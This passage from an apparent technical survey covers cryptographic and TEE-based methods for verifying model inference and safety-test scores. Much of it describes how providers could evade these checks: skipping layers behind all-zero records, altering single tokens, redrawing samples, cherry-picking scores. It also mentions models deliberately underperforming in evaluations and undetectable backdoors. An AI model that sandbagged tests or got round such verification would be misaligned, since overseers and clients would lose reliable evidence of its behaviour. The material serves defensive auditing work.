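The seed also prevents a provider from hiding a compressed model by adjusting the temperature. This adjustment can defeat tests that measure only whether the tokens are about as likely as they should be. When Karvonen and colleagues tried it, Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

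The results depend on what the verifier accepts as honest. For one Qwen model, two common software packages differed about as much as 8-bit cache storage differs from 16-bit. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably left one of the packages out of their main honest set, but a verifier that wanted to allow both would have had trouble detecting the 8-bit cache.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights and sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it does not check how the tokens were chosen, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

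All three methods require the verifier to have the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. The company could use these methods to check its own servers, and anyone could use them to check a provider of an open model. The client in the example has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, so it cannot use them. Token-DiFR also requires the seed unless decoding is greedy, and a provider could serve the genuine model only for requests that specify greedy decoding.

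### Sampling a committed computation

With a commitment to the weights, a client can check parts of the computation without having the whole model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a simple version:

1. The provider publishes a Merkle root for the weights.
2. With each reply, it sends a Merkle root for all the activations.
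3. The client picks a random path through the network, starting at an output and choosing one neuron in each layer back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, its inputs and its weights, and the client repeats the calculation.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking neurons at random but found that the traces of different models tend to diverge only in the late layers. A random check in an early layer would therefore often miss a substituted model, while a path always includes the output.

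The provider only has to hash and reveal values, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the proofs are larger than those of full cryptographic systems. Checking a neuron with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 weights and 4,096 activations, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A path with 128 such neurons would take about 2 megabytes.

The security of this method depends partly on experiments. Anchuri and colleagues prove that a test can detect a substitute model if models with very different outputs also have very different activations and the test can find the difference from a few samples. They measured both conditions on image classifiers and versions of Llama-2-7B, and no substitute passed. They also tried to forge activations in three ways, and all attempts failed across millions of paths. The result does not cover the substitution of a coarser number format that rarely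 changes the output.

A provider that can choose its activations freely can evade detection more easily. If it changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 0.024% chance of including that neuron, and the client would need to check about 9,400 paths for a 90% chance of including it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against such a provider as an open problem for language models. Each check also reveals some weights and activations, so their method does not suit a company that wants to keep its model secret.

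**Proving larger pieces.** *Seal, Then Sample* describes Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), which selects whole sections of the model instead of single neurons and proves each selected section cryptographically. Lim and Yong, who wrote the paper, work at TrueOpen and may have a commercial interest in SLP. The provider commits to the values that pass between sections before it learns which sections it must prove. It always proves the first and last sections, which connect the computation to the prompt and the reply.

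Lim and Yong ran SLP on Llama-2-70B, which they divided into 163 sections. The provider proved five of them: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory and produced a 4.34 MiB proof, which a verifier without the weights checked in 46 seconds.

If the provider used a different model throughout, every section would be wrong, so any sample would expose it. If only one of the 161 middle sections were wrong, the sample would have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it. Reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

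As in sampled replay, the provider must not be able to redraw the sample. On GPT-2, a provider that derives the sample from its own commitment can make a new attempt every 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require the challenge to come from outside the provider, after a service has recorded a single commitment for the request.

SLP reduces the work of proving a reply, but it does not prove that the reply came from the model as it is actually served. It uses an integer version of the model, which chose the same token as the floating-point version at about 85% of positions in a test with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). The prototype also lacks zero knowledge, and whoever generated the test parameters for its commitments could use them to forge proofs.

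### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, addresses the client's actual situation, where the weights and the hidden prompt are secret and the server uses floating-point arithmetic. The provider first publishes a *model identifier*, a commitment to its whole configuration:

- the weights as stored, their number formats and the structure of the model
- the tokenizer, the hidden prompts and the stopping rule
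- the sampling rule and a secret key that determines the random draws
- the computing cost of each kind of step
- the rounding error allowed in each kind of step

A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed. Each reply's proof shows that the hidden prompt matches the identifier, and a nonce from the client rules out stored replies. If the company changes its hidden prompt, it has to publish a new identifier, so the client can see that something has changed without seeing the prompt.

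As with FlashProve, the client needs other evidence that the company committed to the model it advertised. Here even the number formats are secret, so the company could advertise 16-bit weights, commit to 4-bit ones and still produce valid proofs.

**A rounding limit for every step.** While the server writes a reply, the software records the inputs and outputs of each large operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The proof later recomputes a selected operation from its recorded inputs and the committed weights. Each check starts from the values the server used, so rounding errors do not build up from one layer to the next.

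A fixed tolerance would not work even for a single operation. Suppose each term of a sum can be wrong by 0.1%. The sums 1,000 − 999 and 0.5 + 0.5 both equal 1, but the first can be wrong by about 2 and the second by only 0.001. A tolerance wide enough for the first would accept any answer from about −1 to 3 for the second. FlashProve-Next therefore calculates the tolerance from the sizes of the terms.

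Checking every matrix multiplication also makes the test much more sensitive. When Song simulated 8-bit weights, checks at the boundaries between layers flagged 3.3% of the computation, while checks on individual operations flagged 68%, which was all of the computation that used those weights.

In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest operations exceeded its limit, but only after Song turned off a default PyTorch setting that adds some partial sums in 16 bits. With the setting on, three-quarters of the tested results for two kinds of matrix in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limit, by a factor of up to 31. The more precise arithmetic slows the server by 1–3%. Because the provider must change this setting and adopt Song's sampling rule, the claim that native serving stays unmodified is too strong.

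### Where 315 and 2,073 samples come from

After the reply is complete, the provider commits to the record, and a hash selects the samples. FlashProve-Next samples separately from three pools: the computation for the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, most samples could fall on a long prompt and miss a reply written by a smaller model. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply 500, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

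If a share σ of one pool is wrong, k samples all miss it with a probability of (1 − σ)ᵏ. Because the provider can redraw the sample by altering its commitment, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The overall chance of error must stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, and Song reserves half of that for faults other than unlucky samples. This gives

2⁶⁴ · (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, or (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

With a threshold of 0.5, each sample halves the chance of a miss, so 105 samples are enough. With a threshold of 0.1, each sample multiplies that chance by 0.9, so the same result takes 691 samples.

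| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 |
| 0.01 (same formula) | 7,242 | 21,726 |

Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of samples, so a threshold of 0.1 takes about 6.6 times as long to prove as one of 0.5. Fewer samples are needed if the client supplies a random seed after the provider has committed. For that case, Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a larger error of 2⁻²⁰, which requires 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all.

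### What the thresholds permit

At the default threshold of 0.5, the claim is still true if 49% of the computation is wrong and 49% of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song writes that a provider could do this on every reply and still be accepted, but the test is stricter than the claim because every sampled item must be correct. With 105 samples, a 49% share would be missed about once in 2¹⁰² draws. A provider willing to make a trillion draws could expect to hide errors in about 23% of one pool.

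Small changes are much easier to hide. If the provider changes one token in a 500-token reply, turning "not safe" into "very safe", the 105 samples have only a 19% chance of including that token. If they do include it, the provider can draw again. Song excludes such tampering from the guarantee. A client who depends on every word needs a proof that covers every token, as Sable's does for its integer model.

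The default threshold makes more sense against a provider that cheats to save money, because the savings usually come from changes that affect much of the computation. When Song replaced Qwen3-0.6B with a smaller model, 82% of the computation failed the direct checks.

One exception was a loophole that let a provider skip every other layer and record all-zero inputs for the omitted matrix multiplications. These operations would pass because zero times any matrix is zero. Skipping the layers saved 38% of the computation, but the direct checks flagged only 0.01%.

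To fix this, Song counts a step as wrong if any step that feeds into it, up to three levels back, is wrong. A table in the paper gives the flagged share after this change as 98.7%, but the text gives 38%. The difference matters because 38% is below the default threshold.

Another gap is that, in long conversations, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention if this changes the result by less than rounding might. Song estimates that a provider who knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 33–37% of the computation at 32,768 tokens, even with an extra check. Ignoring them would barely affect the recorded results, so the gap matters most to someone using the proof to measure how much computation the provider did.

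### Full proofs, prototypes and estimates

Song has produced complete proofs of replies only for small models, and only Qwen3-0.6B had the planned number of samples.

| Kind of result | Model | What Song did |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply, 315 samples | Qwen3-0.6B | 65 minutes for 152 tokens, including the prompt; 150 MB proof; 12 seconds to check |
| Full reply, 153 samples with a client's seed | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.5 minutes on a larger processor; 8 MiB proof; 11 seconds to check |
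| Reduced test, 6 samples | Qwen3-4B | 4.6 minutes; 8 MiB proof; 7 seconds to check |
| Component test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.5 seconds for 64 pieces of matrices with public weights; no link to the served reply |
| Estimate | 70 and 400 billion parameters | The size of one part of the proof |

The first run took about 1,000 times as long as writing the reply, and it checked only one level back for faulty inputs instead of three. The second took about 103 times as long as writing the reply, but it used a newer proof system for which Song has not yet completed the proof of zero knowledge. With two samples per pool, the reduced test would miss a half-wrong computation one time in four. Although the test shows that the software can handle a larger model, it gives little protection against cheating.

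Recording the values also slows the server. In the latest version, this reduced the speed of Qwen3-4B by 1% for one short request and 13% for eight long ones. To keep the computation for proving close to that for serving, Song suggests committing to every reply but proving only 1% of them. The client would then have a proof for a particular reply only if the audit happened to select it.

### Comparing the guarantees

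| Method | Who can check | What stays hidden from the checker | What deviation can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Someone with the weights and the full prompt | Neither the weights nor the prompt | Activations within the fixed thresholds; text that another model wrote |
| Token-DiFR | Someone with the weights, the full prompt and, for random sampling, the seed | Neither the weights nor the prompt | Average margins no larger than honest hardware produces; cheating on a small share of a batch |
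| Sampled paths | Anyone with the weight commitment | Only the values not yet opened; the structure is public | A model with similar outputs; one changed neuron in a layer of 4,096, at least 99.98% of the time per path |
| SLP | Anyone with the registered model's commitments | No guarantee of secrecy | One wrong section out of 161, 98.1% of the time with three samples; differences between the integer model and the original |
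| FlashProve-Next | Anyone with the identifier, request, reply and proof | Weights, structure, number formats, hidden prompt and hidden reasoning, by design | Rounding within each step's limit; wrong shares below 50% per pool with 315 samples, or below 10% with 2,073 |

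## Proving a test score

The company also says that its model scored 90% on a safety test. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the model gave an acceptable reply to 900. To prove the score, the company has to prove each reply and also show that it asked every question, marked the replies by the declared rule and added up the marks correctly.

### The relation for a score

The public statement has six parts:

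- C, a commitment to the weights.
- D, a commitment to the test, a list of N questions with their reference answers.
- The prompt format, which turns a question into the exact text that the model receives.
- The decoding rule, including the length limit and any random seed.
- The scoring function g, which gives each reply a mark from 0 to 1.
- v, the published score.

The weights and the replies form the witness, along with the questions if the test is secret. Write qᵢ for a question, aᵢ for its reference answer and yᵢ for the model's reply. The relation then has four conditions:

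1. C is a commitment to the weights W.
2. D is a commitment to the N pairs (qᵢ, aᵢ), with none missing and none added.
3. For every i from 1 to N, yᵢ is the complete reply of the model with weights W to question qᵢ, under the declared prompt format and decoding rule.
4. v = (1/N) · Σ g(qᵢ, yᵢ, aᵢ).

On a safety test, it matters that the reply is complete, because a reply might begin "I can't help with that" and then give the dangerous instructions. If the company could cut it off after the first sentence, the reply would count as a refusal.

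### How valid replies can add up to a misleading score

Suppose the company publishes proofs of 944 replies, of which 850 (90%) are acceptable. But the test had 1,000 questions, and the company left out 56 of the 150 that the model got wrong. The true score is 85%, even though every proof is valid.

Leaving items out of a test score can look reasonable. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from the MMLU exam. It scored 51.4% when they counted as wrong any reply their program could not read, and 57.4% when they excluded those replies. Either rule is defensible, but a company that picks the rule after seeing the results can gain six points.

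A company could also raise its score by repeating the test and publishing only the best run. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three set-ups and got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, a spread they attributed to random sampling of tokens. Choosing the best reply to each question would raise the score far more. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, keeping the better of two replies raises the score from 50% to 75%.

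A company can also test several models and publish only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, and then published the top scorer. Suppose 27 variants, each of which would score 88% in the long run, take a 1,000-question test. If chance affected each score independently, the highest would average about 90%. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller.

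The relation prevents some of this. D fixes the list of questions, and the company can commit to the prompt format, decoding rule and scoring function before it sees any results. If the auditor supplies the random seed, the company can't try several sets of random draws. But the relation covers only one evaluation, so it doesn't show how many others the company ran without reporting them. To show that, the company would have to register each evaluation publicly before it starts and report every result. An easier solution is for the evaluator to keep the questions secret, so that nobody else can run the test.

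### One proof for each question

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general tool for proving performance claims. The tool converts a model's operations into equations that a proof system can check. The provider runs the model on the test as usual, then proves that the model produced each output from its input. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so a later user can ask for a proof of a new reply and check that its hash matches the one in the test proofs.

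The provider can publish all the proofs and let readers calculate the score. Readers can then look for other patterns, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes with some groups of people. But a competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the provider can make a further proof that all the separate proofs are valid and that their marks give the stated score. It then publishes only the score and this further proof, so readers can't look for other patterns.

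South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models. Proving took 0.3 seconds per item for a simple classifier with 3,600 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB file of proving data. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take about a month on one machine.

Proving has become much faster since then. Solberg's Sable system proves 4,096 tokens of a model more than 100,000 times as large in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. If each question and reply fit within that length, proving the replies to the company's 1,000 questions would take about 26 hours on one graphics processor and cost $64. Proving a score costs much less than proving a live service, because the company has to do it only once for each version of the model. The proof would still apply to the integer version, and a company with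 secret weights would need a system that hides them.

### Audits over hidden data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from test questions to the training data. Its system, ZkAudit, can prove the result of any agreed function of the committed data and weights. A test score is the case in which the function runs the model on a set of questions and ignores the training data, but the paper demonstrates ZkAudit with other functions.

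One audit tested whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film. The proof estimated the film's rank from a random sample of other films. With 600 samples, the estimate had a margin of error of 5 percentage points and cost $0.42. With 14,979 samples, the margin was 1 point and the cost was $10.59. By the usual formula for such samples, each margin holds with about 90% probability.

Another audit compared every image in a training set with a copyright holder's picture. It cost $108 for about 1,000 images of flowers. Such an audit could miss a cropped or recoloured copy if it uses a poor measure of similarity.

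Both audits used small models, and the method reveals the model's architecture. At the same ten cents per item, extending the copyright audit to a language model like OPEN-1B, whose dataset has 332 million documents, would cost $33 million. The result would also mean little without the proof of training, because the company could have trained on other documents, and that proof is still too expensive for a large model.

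### zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT avoids this problem by leaving the training data out. Its audit has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure L and a range of acceptable values. The trainer converts the model's architecture and L into equations.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts S and reveals them.
4. The trainer runs the model on S, commits to the intermediate values and sends the result v.
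5. The trainer uses sumchecks and lookup arguments to prove each layer, working back from v to S.
6. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v lies in the acceptable range.

The standard measure is the loss. The auditor can also choose the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, or the loss on a set of model refusals. None of these measures the share of correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and two wrong answers 0.30 each. With greedy decoding, it answers correctly and has a loss of 0.92. A second model gives the right answer 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss is lower, at 0.80. A proof of a test score therefore needs an L that includes choosing the answer and marking it.

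Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs are 17–20 MiB, and committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes another 138–206 seconds.

These times are estimates rather than measurements of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, using artificial numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. For some non-linear operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. The totals cover one text of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per text, 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours. The totals are a useful guide to the main costs, but they do not show that the prototype can prove a real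 model's result from start to finish.

**Why the title mentions training.** The paper's full title includes the phrase "efficient zero knowledge proof of training", but the relation v = L(f(S)) is an evaluation. Liang and colleagues reason that developers usually judge training by the loss on held-out texts, so they treat that loss as the outcome of training.

The paper compares its 41–59 seconds with the 882 seconds Kaizen takes to prove one training step of a much smaller network. The two systems prove different claims, so the comparison does not show that proving training has become faster. Liang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

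The choice of texts also affects the result. Liang and colleagues cite published work in which further training on biomedical texts reduced the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised it from 1.19 to 1.63 on the kind of text the model was originally trained on. A proof about the biomedical texts alone would show only the improvement.

### Keeping both the questions and the weights secret

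Once the auditor has revealed S, the company can train its next model on it, so the auditor needs new questions for every audit. Good questions take time to write. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed keeping test sets private for this reason. But an evaluator who sends private questions through the API reveals them to the provider, and the provider is unlikely to hand over its weights so that the evaluator can run the model itself.

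A TEE can hold both secrets. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an audit works as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and publishes a signed report containing a new encryption key.
2. The company and the auditor check the report. The company then uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and marking code.
3. The TEE runs the test and produces a single total.
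4. It signs the total together with hashes of the weights, the questions and the code, and publishes the result in a public log.

They tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time ran only on CPUs. To make the model fit, they compressed its weights to 4 bits each.

| | 4-bit, in the TEE | 4-bit, same number of cores, no TEE | 16-bit, on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
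| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in the table give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the TEE.

In an optional step, a TEE compresses the model and signs hashes of the original and compressed versions to show where the compressed model came from. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the compressed model can then serve as a "valid approximation" for the original. Their results give reason for caution, since the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower, although a smaller limit on text length explains part of the gap.

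**The double-blind pilot.** TEEs on graphics processors have since made such tests practical for commercial models. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test of a Google DeepMind model in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. Trask and colleagues identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model answered private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, inside a protected H100 processor. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content specific to Singapore.

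Two years earlier, OpenMined, the non-profit whose software the pilot used, had tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that both were public, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

Model owners and evaluators may also want to hide parts of their code, and each side must then be sure that the other's hidden code will not copy its data out of the TEE. Trask and colleagues address this by letting hidden code call only functions on a permitted list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. The TEE runs the code only after both sides have approved it. This protects the secrets, but it does not show that the hidden code treats test questions the same way as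 customers' requests.

Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. In the pilot, Google owned the model and operated the cloud, so an evaluator who distrusted Google had to rely on the chip makers.

Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, citing earlier work by Nvidia. It can be higher when auditors inspect a model's internal values. According to Tinfoil (2026), whose product the test used, the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 processors.

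In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for using multiple graphics processors together as a limit of TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between processors, so a model no longer has to fit on one. A TEE is therefore the most practical option for evaluating a very large model with secret questions, if both sides accept the trust it requires.

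Readers who see only the total cannot judge the questions. South and colleagues note that readers can learn nothing from a score on a private test by itself. If the company wrote the test, it could have asked 1,000 trivial questions. Readers need an independent evaluator to vouch for the test, or a commitment that the evaluator later opens. After retiring the questions, the evaluator can publish them so that anyone can check them against D.

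### The margin of error in a correct score

Even a perfectly computed score is an estimate if the questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this, about ±1.9 points, which gives a range of 88.1% to 91.9%. No proof of computation can narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The evaluator would need 4,000 questions to halve it.

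This matters when a rule requires a company's model to reach a threshold score. If the threshold is 90%, a model whose long-run accuracy is 89% will still pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the test consists of 100 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, and for each scenario the model gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the margin grows to ±5.9 points.

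When failures are rare, the margin of error is especially wide relative to the measured rate. Schnabl and colleagues counted toxic replies to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. The compressed model in the TEE gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the prompts, and the original to 2.6%. With 12 toxic replies out of 500, the compressed model's true rate could be from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so the test cannot show which version is safer.

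### Seen questions, weak tests and weak effort

**The model may have seen the questions.** A model that has memorised 500 of the 1,000 questions and gets 80% of the others right scores 900, the same as a model that gets 90% right without having seen any. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They also cite later work in which leaks inflated larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores.

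An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new questions after the company has committed to its weights. Secret questions also help, but only if nobody has already sent them to the company through its API. Otherwise the company needs separate evidence that the questions were not in its training data, such as Liu and Sharma's searchable record of a training run. A search of that record could miss a paraphrase. If the auditor writes new questions by changing only the names and numbers in old ones, a model that has memorised the pattern will still do well.

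**The test may not measure the danger.** A useless model that refuses every request would score 100% on a test containing only harmful requests. A model that refuses plainly worded requests could also score 100%, even if it complied when a user rephrased them. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or about nine in a set of 500. A low rate of toxic replies on that set is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

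**The test may not bring out the model's full ability.** When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, the company benefits from a low score. It could use a poor prompt, set a short length limit or withhold tools, and still correctly prove the result. Prompting can change a score substantially. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed Llama model scored 58.9% on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. They attribute the difference from a published score of 66.7%, obtained with five examples, to prompting.

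Fixing the prompt format in advance does not help if the company chose a bad one. The auditor needs to choose the format, or try several and report the highest score. Even then, the model may deliberately underperform. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that do this in evaluations. The proof would correctly show that these weights produced these poor answers, but not what the same weights could do with a different prompt or a little more training.

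### When another model marks the replies

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter, but safety tests often need a judgement about a whole reply. Many evaluators use another model as the grader. The scoring function g then includes a second language model, so the public statement must also include a commitment to the grader's weights, instructions and decoding rule. The company must also prove the grader's output for each reply, which could take longer than proving the replies if the grader is large.

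If the grader runs on another company's API, the prover cannot produce that proof itself. The other company would have to supply it, or at least sign each request and response. A signature shows who sent the mark, but the verifier must still trust that the signer used the declared grader.

The proof also carries over the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of acceptable replies and accepts 10% of unacceptable ones. A model with a true rate of 90% would then score

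0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%.

People can estimate these error rates by marking a random sample of the replies. The auditor should keep the grader secret until the company has committed to its weights. Otherwise, the company could train its model to write replies that this grader tends to accept.

### When the model uses tools

In some tests, a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, to complete a task. The model writes a command, the tool returns a result, and the model continues with that result in its prompt. A proof that the model's tokens were computed correctly does not cover the tool's results. The company could replace a search result with the answer to the question, and every token the model wrote afterwards would still be computed correctly from its prompt.

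Each tool response therefore has to be part of the relation. How to bind it depends on the tool:

- For a calculator or a program that always gives the same result, the company can prove the tool's computation too.
- For a database or a set of web pages, the auditor can commit to a copy in advance, and the company proves that each response came from that copy.
- For a live website, the company needs a signed response from the site, with the time and the request included.
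- For a person who plays the part of a user, someone has to sign a record of what that person wrote.

South and colleagues consider HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs and the evaluator runs them. If the company publishes the programs, anyone can run them and check the score. If it keeps them secret, it has to prove that the model wrote every token in the right order, and also that each program ran correctly and gave the stated output.

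A signed log of the test is easier to produce but proves less. Liu and Sharma let developers record an evaluation's inputs and outputs in the same chain as a training run, even when the test needs an outside environment. Their leaderboard does not verify the scoring, so readers have to rescore the recorded outputs themselves or trust the developer.

A TEE can run the model, the tools and the marking code together, which avoids proving each of them separately. But tools that use the internet conflict with the secrecy of a double-blind test. Trask and colleagues block outgoing messages so that hidden code cannot leak the questions. This also blocks web searches, which could reveal parts of the questions to the search engine. The evaluator can put a copy of the web pages inside the TEE, but the score would then measure how the model performs with that copy, not the live web.

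## Joining the proofs for one released model

The company may have good evidence for each of its four claims, and the client can still draw a false conclusion from them. Each proof refers to one particular file, and a model usually passes through several files before it answers anyone. An invented release might have five:

1. The base weights, as they came out of the training run.
2. The fine-tuned weights, which consist of the base weights and the client's LoRA matrices.
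3. A merged copy, for which the company adds the LoRA matrices to the base weights to get a single file.
4. An 8-bit copy of the merged file, which needs about half the memory.
5. The served model, which is the 8-bit copy together with a hidden prompt, a tokenizer and decoding rules.

### Which commitments still match

One weight is enough to illustrate the release. As in the earlier LoRA example, it starts at 2, and fine-tuning adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

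| File | The weight | Does the previous commitment still match? | What connects this file to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | | The training proof ends with this file |
| Fine-tuned | 2, plus 0.2 × 0.5 | Yes for the base weights; the LoRA matrices need their own | The fine-tuning proof |
| Merged | 2.09375 | No | A proof of the merge |
| 8-bit | 53 | No | A proof of the rounding |
| Served | 53 | Yes for the weights, but it does not cover the prompt | A commitment to the whole configuration |

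The merged weight is not 2.1 because, between 2 and 4, the 16-bit format bf16 can store only multiples of 1/64. An addition of 0.005 would disappear, since 2.005 rounds back to 2. A proof of the merge therefore has to cover both the product BA, which sumcheck can prove, and the rounding. It also has to show that every weight outside the adapted matrices stayed the same, or the company could change those weights freely.

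The 8-bit copy stores each row of weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127, in a unit that depends on the row. If the largest weight in the row is 5, the unit is 5/127, or about 0.039, and a weight of 2.09375 is stored as 53. The proof has to show that the stored number is within half a unit of the original weight. 53 units make about 2.087, which is within that limit, while 52 and 54 units are too far away.

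The relation must also fix the unit. If the company could choose a unit of 20, every weight in the row would round to 0 and every 0 would be within half a unit of the original, so the company could pass off a row of zeros as a correct 8-bit copy. Some conversion methods use sample texts to decide how to round, and for those the relation must include the texts.

An auditor who may see both files can repeat the conversion and compare hashes without a cryptographic proof, as long as the conversion program fixes the order in which it adds the terms of BA. For secret weights, a proof should be practical because the company makes it once per release. At five lookups per weight, a model with 32 billion weights would need about 160 billion lookups, compared with the 700 billion in a single Sable proof for 16,384 tokens.

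### A true score for another file

Suppose the company ran its safety test on the merged file, without the hidden prompt, and 900 of the 1,000 replies were acceptable. The service runs the 8-bit copy with the hidden prompt, which tells the model to answer paying customers in full. With that prompt, perhaps only 700 replies would be acceptable. The company can publish a valid proof of the 90% score alongside valid proofs of the service's replies, and a client who doesn't compare the commitments will think the service scored 90%.

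Adding a proof of the rounding does not fix this. The proof shows where the 8-bit weights came from, so the claims about training and fine-tuning carry over to them, but the score does not, because rounding can change how the model behaves. A trainer who knows the rounding rule could even set many weights close to the points where rounding changes direction, so that the 16-bit model passes the test but the 8-bit copy behaves differently, even though the company converted it correctly.

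The company should therefore run the test on the served model, with the hidden prompt in place. It can then tie the score and the replies to the same commitment, such as the model identifier in FlashProve-Next, which covers both the prompt and the weights. Whenever the company changes the prompt, it has to repeat the test or stop quoting the score.

A client can check the match without a proof of every reply. In the approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the provider sends the reply at once and proves it later, or only if the client challenges it. Each challenge covers a single reply. If the provider uses another model for one reply in ten, 22 random challenges have a 90% chance of including at least one such reply. The weight hash that links these proofs to the test does not cover the prompt, so the client has to compare the prompt separately.

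A good evaluation score cannot replace the proofs of the served model's origin either. Another survey titled *SoK*, by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), covers federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. It cites a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Proofs that use different numbers

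Two proofs about the same weights can have commitments that don't match, because the weights are encoded differently. The hash in a training record like OPEN-1B's is computed from the bits of a file. A proof system such as Sable commits to whole numbers modulo a prime, and another system may use a different prime. For example, the weight −40 is 61 modulo 101 and 63 modulo 103, so even a one-weight model would have two unrelated commitments.

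Hidden random values cause the same difficulty within one system. FlashProve's commitments contain them, so two commitments to the same model look unrelated. When a provider renews its commitment, a client cannot tell whether the provider has also switched to another model.

If both commitments use the same prime, the provider can open them at one random point that the verifier picks after seeing both. Two different sets of weights would almost never give the same value at that point.

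If the two proof systems use different primes, the verifier can compare sums of weights instead. The verifier picks about half the weights at random, and the provider proves their total in each system. If the two sets of weights differ anywhere, each random selection has at least a 50% chance of giving different totals, so the chance that 40 selections all miss the difference is at most about one in a trillion. This works only if both systems also prove that every weight lies between −127 and 127, and if the totals are too small to wrap around either prime. With Sable's prime of about 2.1 billion, one total can cover about 8 million weights, so a large model needs thousands of totals.

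The verifier has to make the selections itself so that the provider cannot redraw them. Publishing the totals would reveal some information about the weights, so a provider that keeps its weights secret would have to compare the totals inside a zero-knowledge proof.

A simpler solution is to let an auditor or a TEE see the weights once, compute both commitments and sign a statement that they match. If the commitments contain hidden random values, the company has to supply those too. The client then trusts the signer for this one step.

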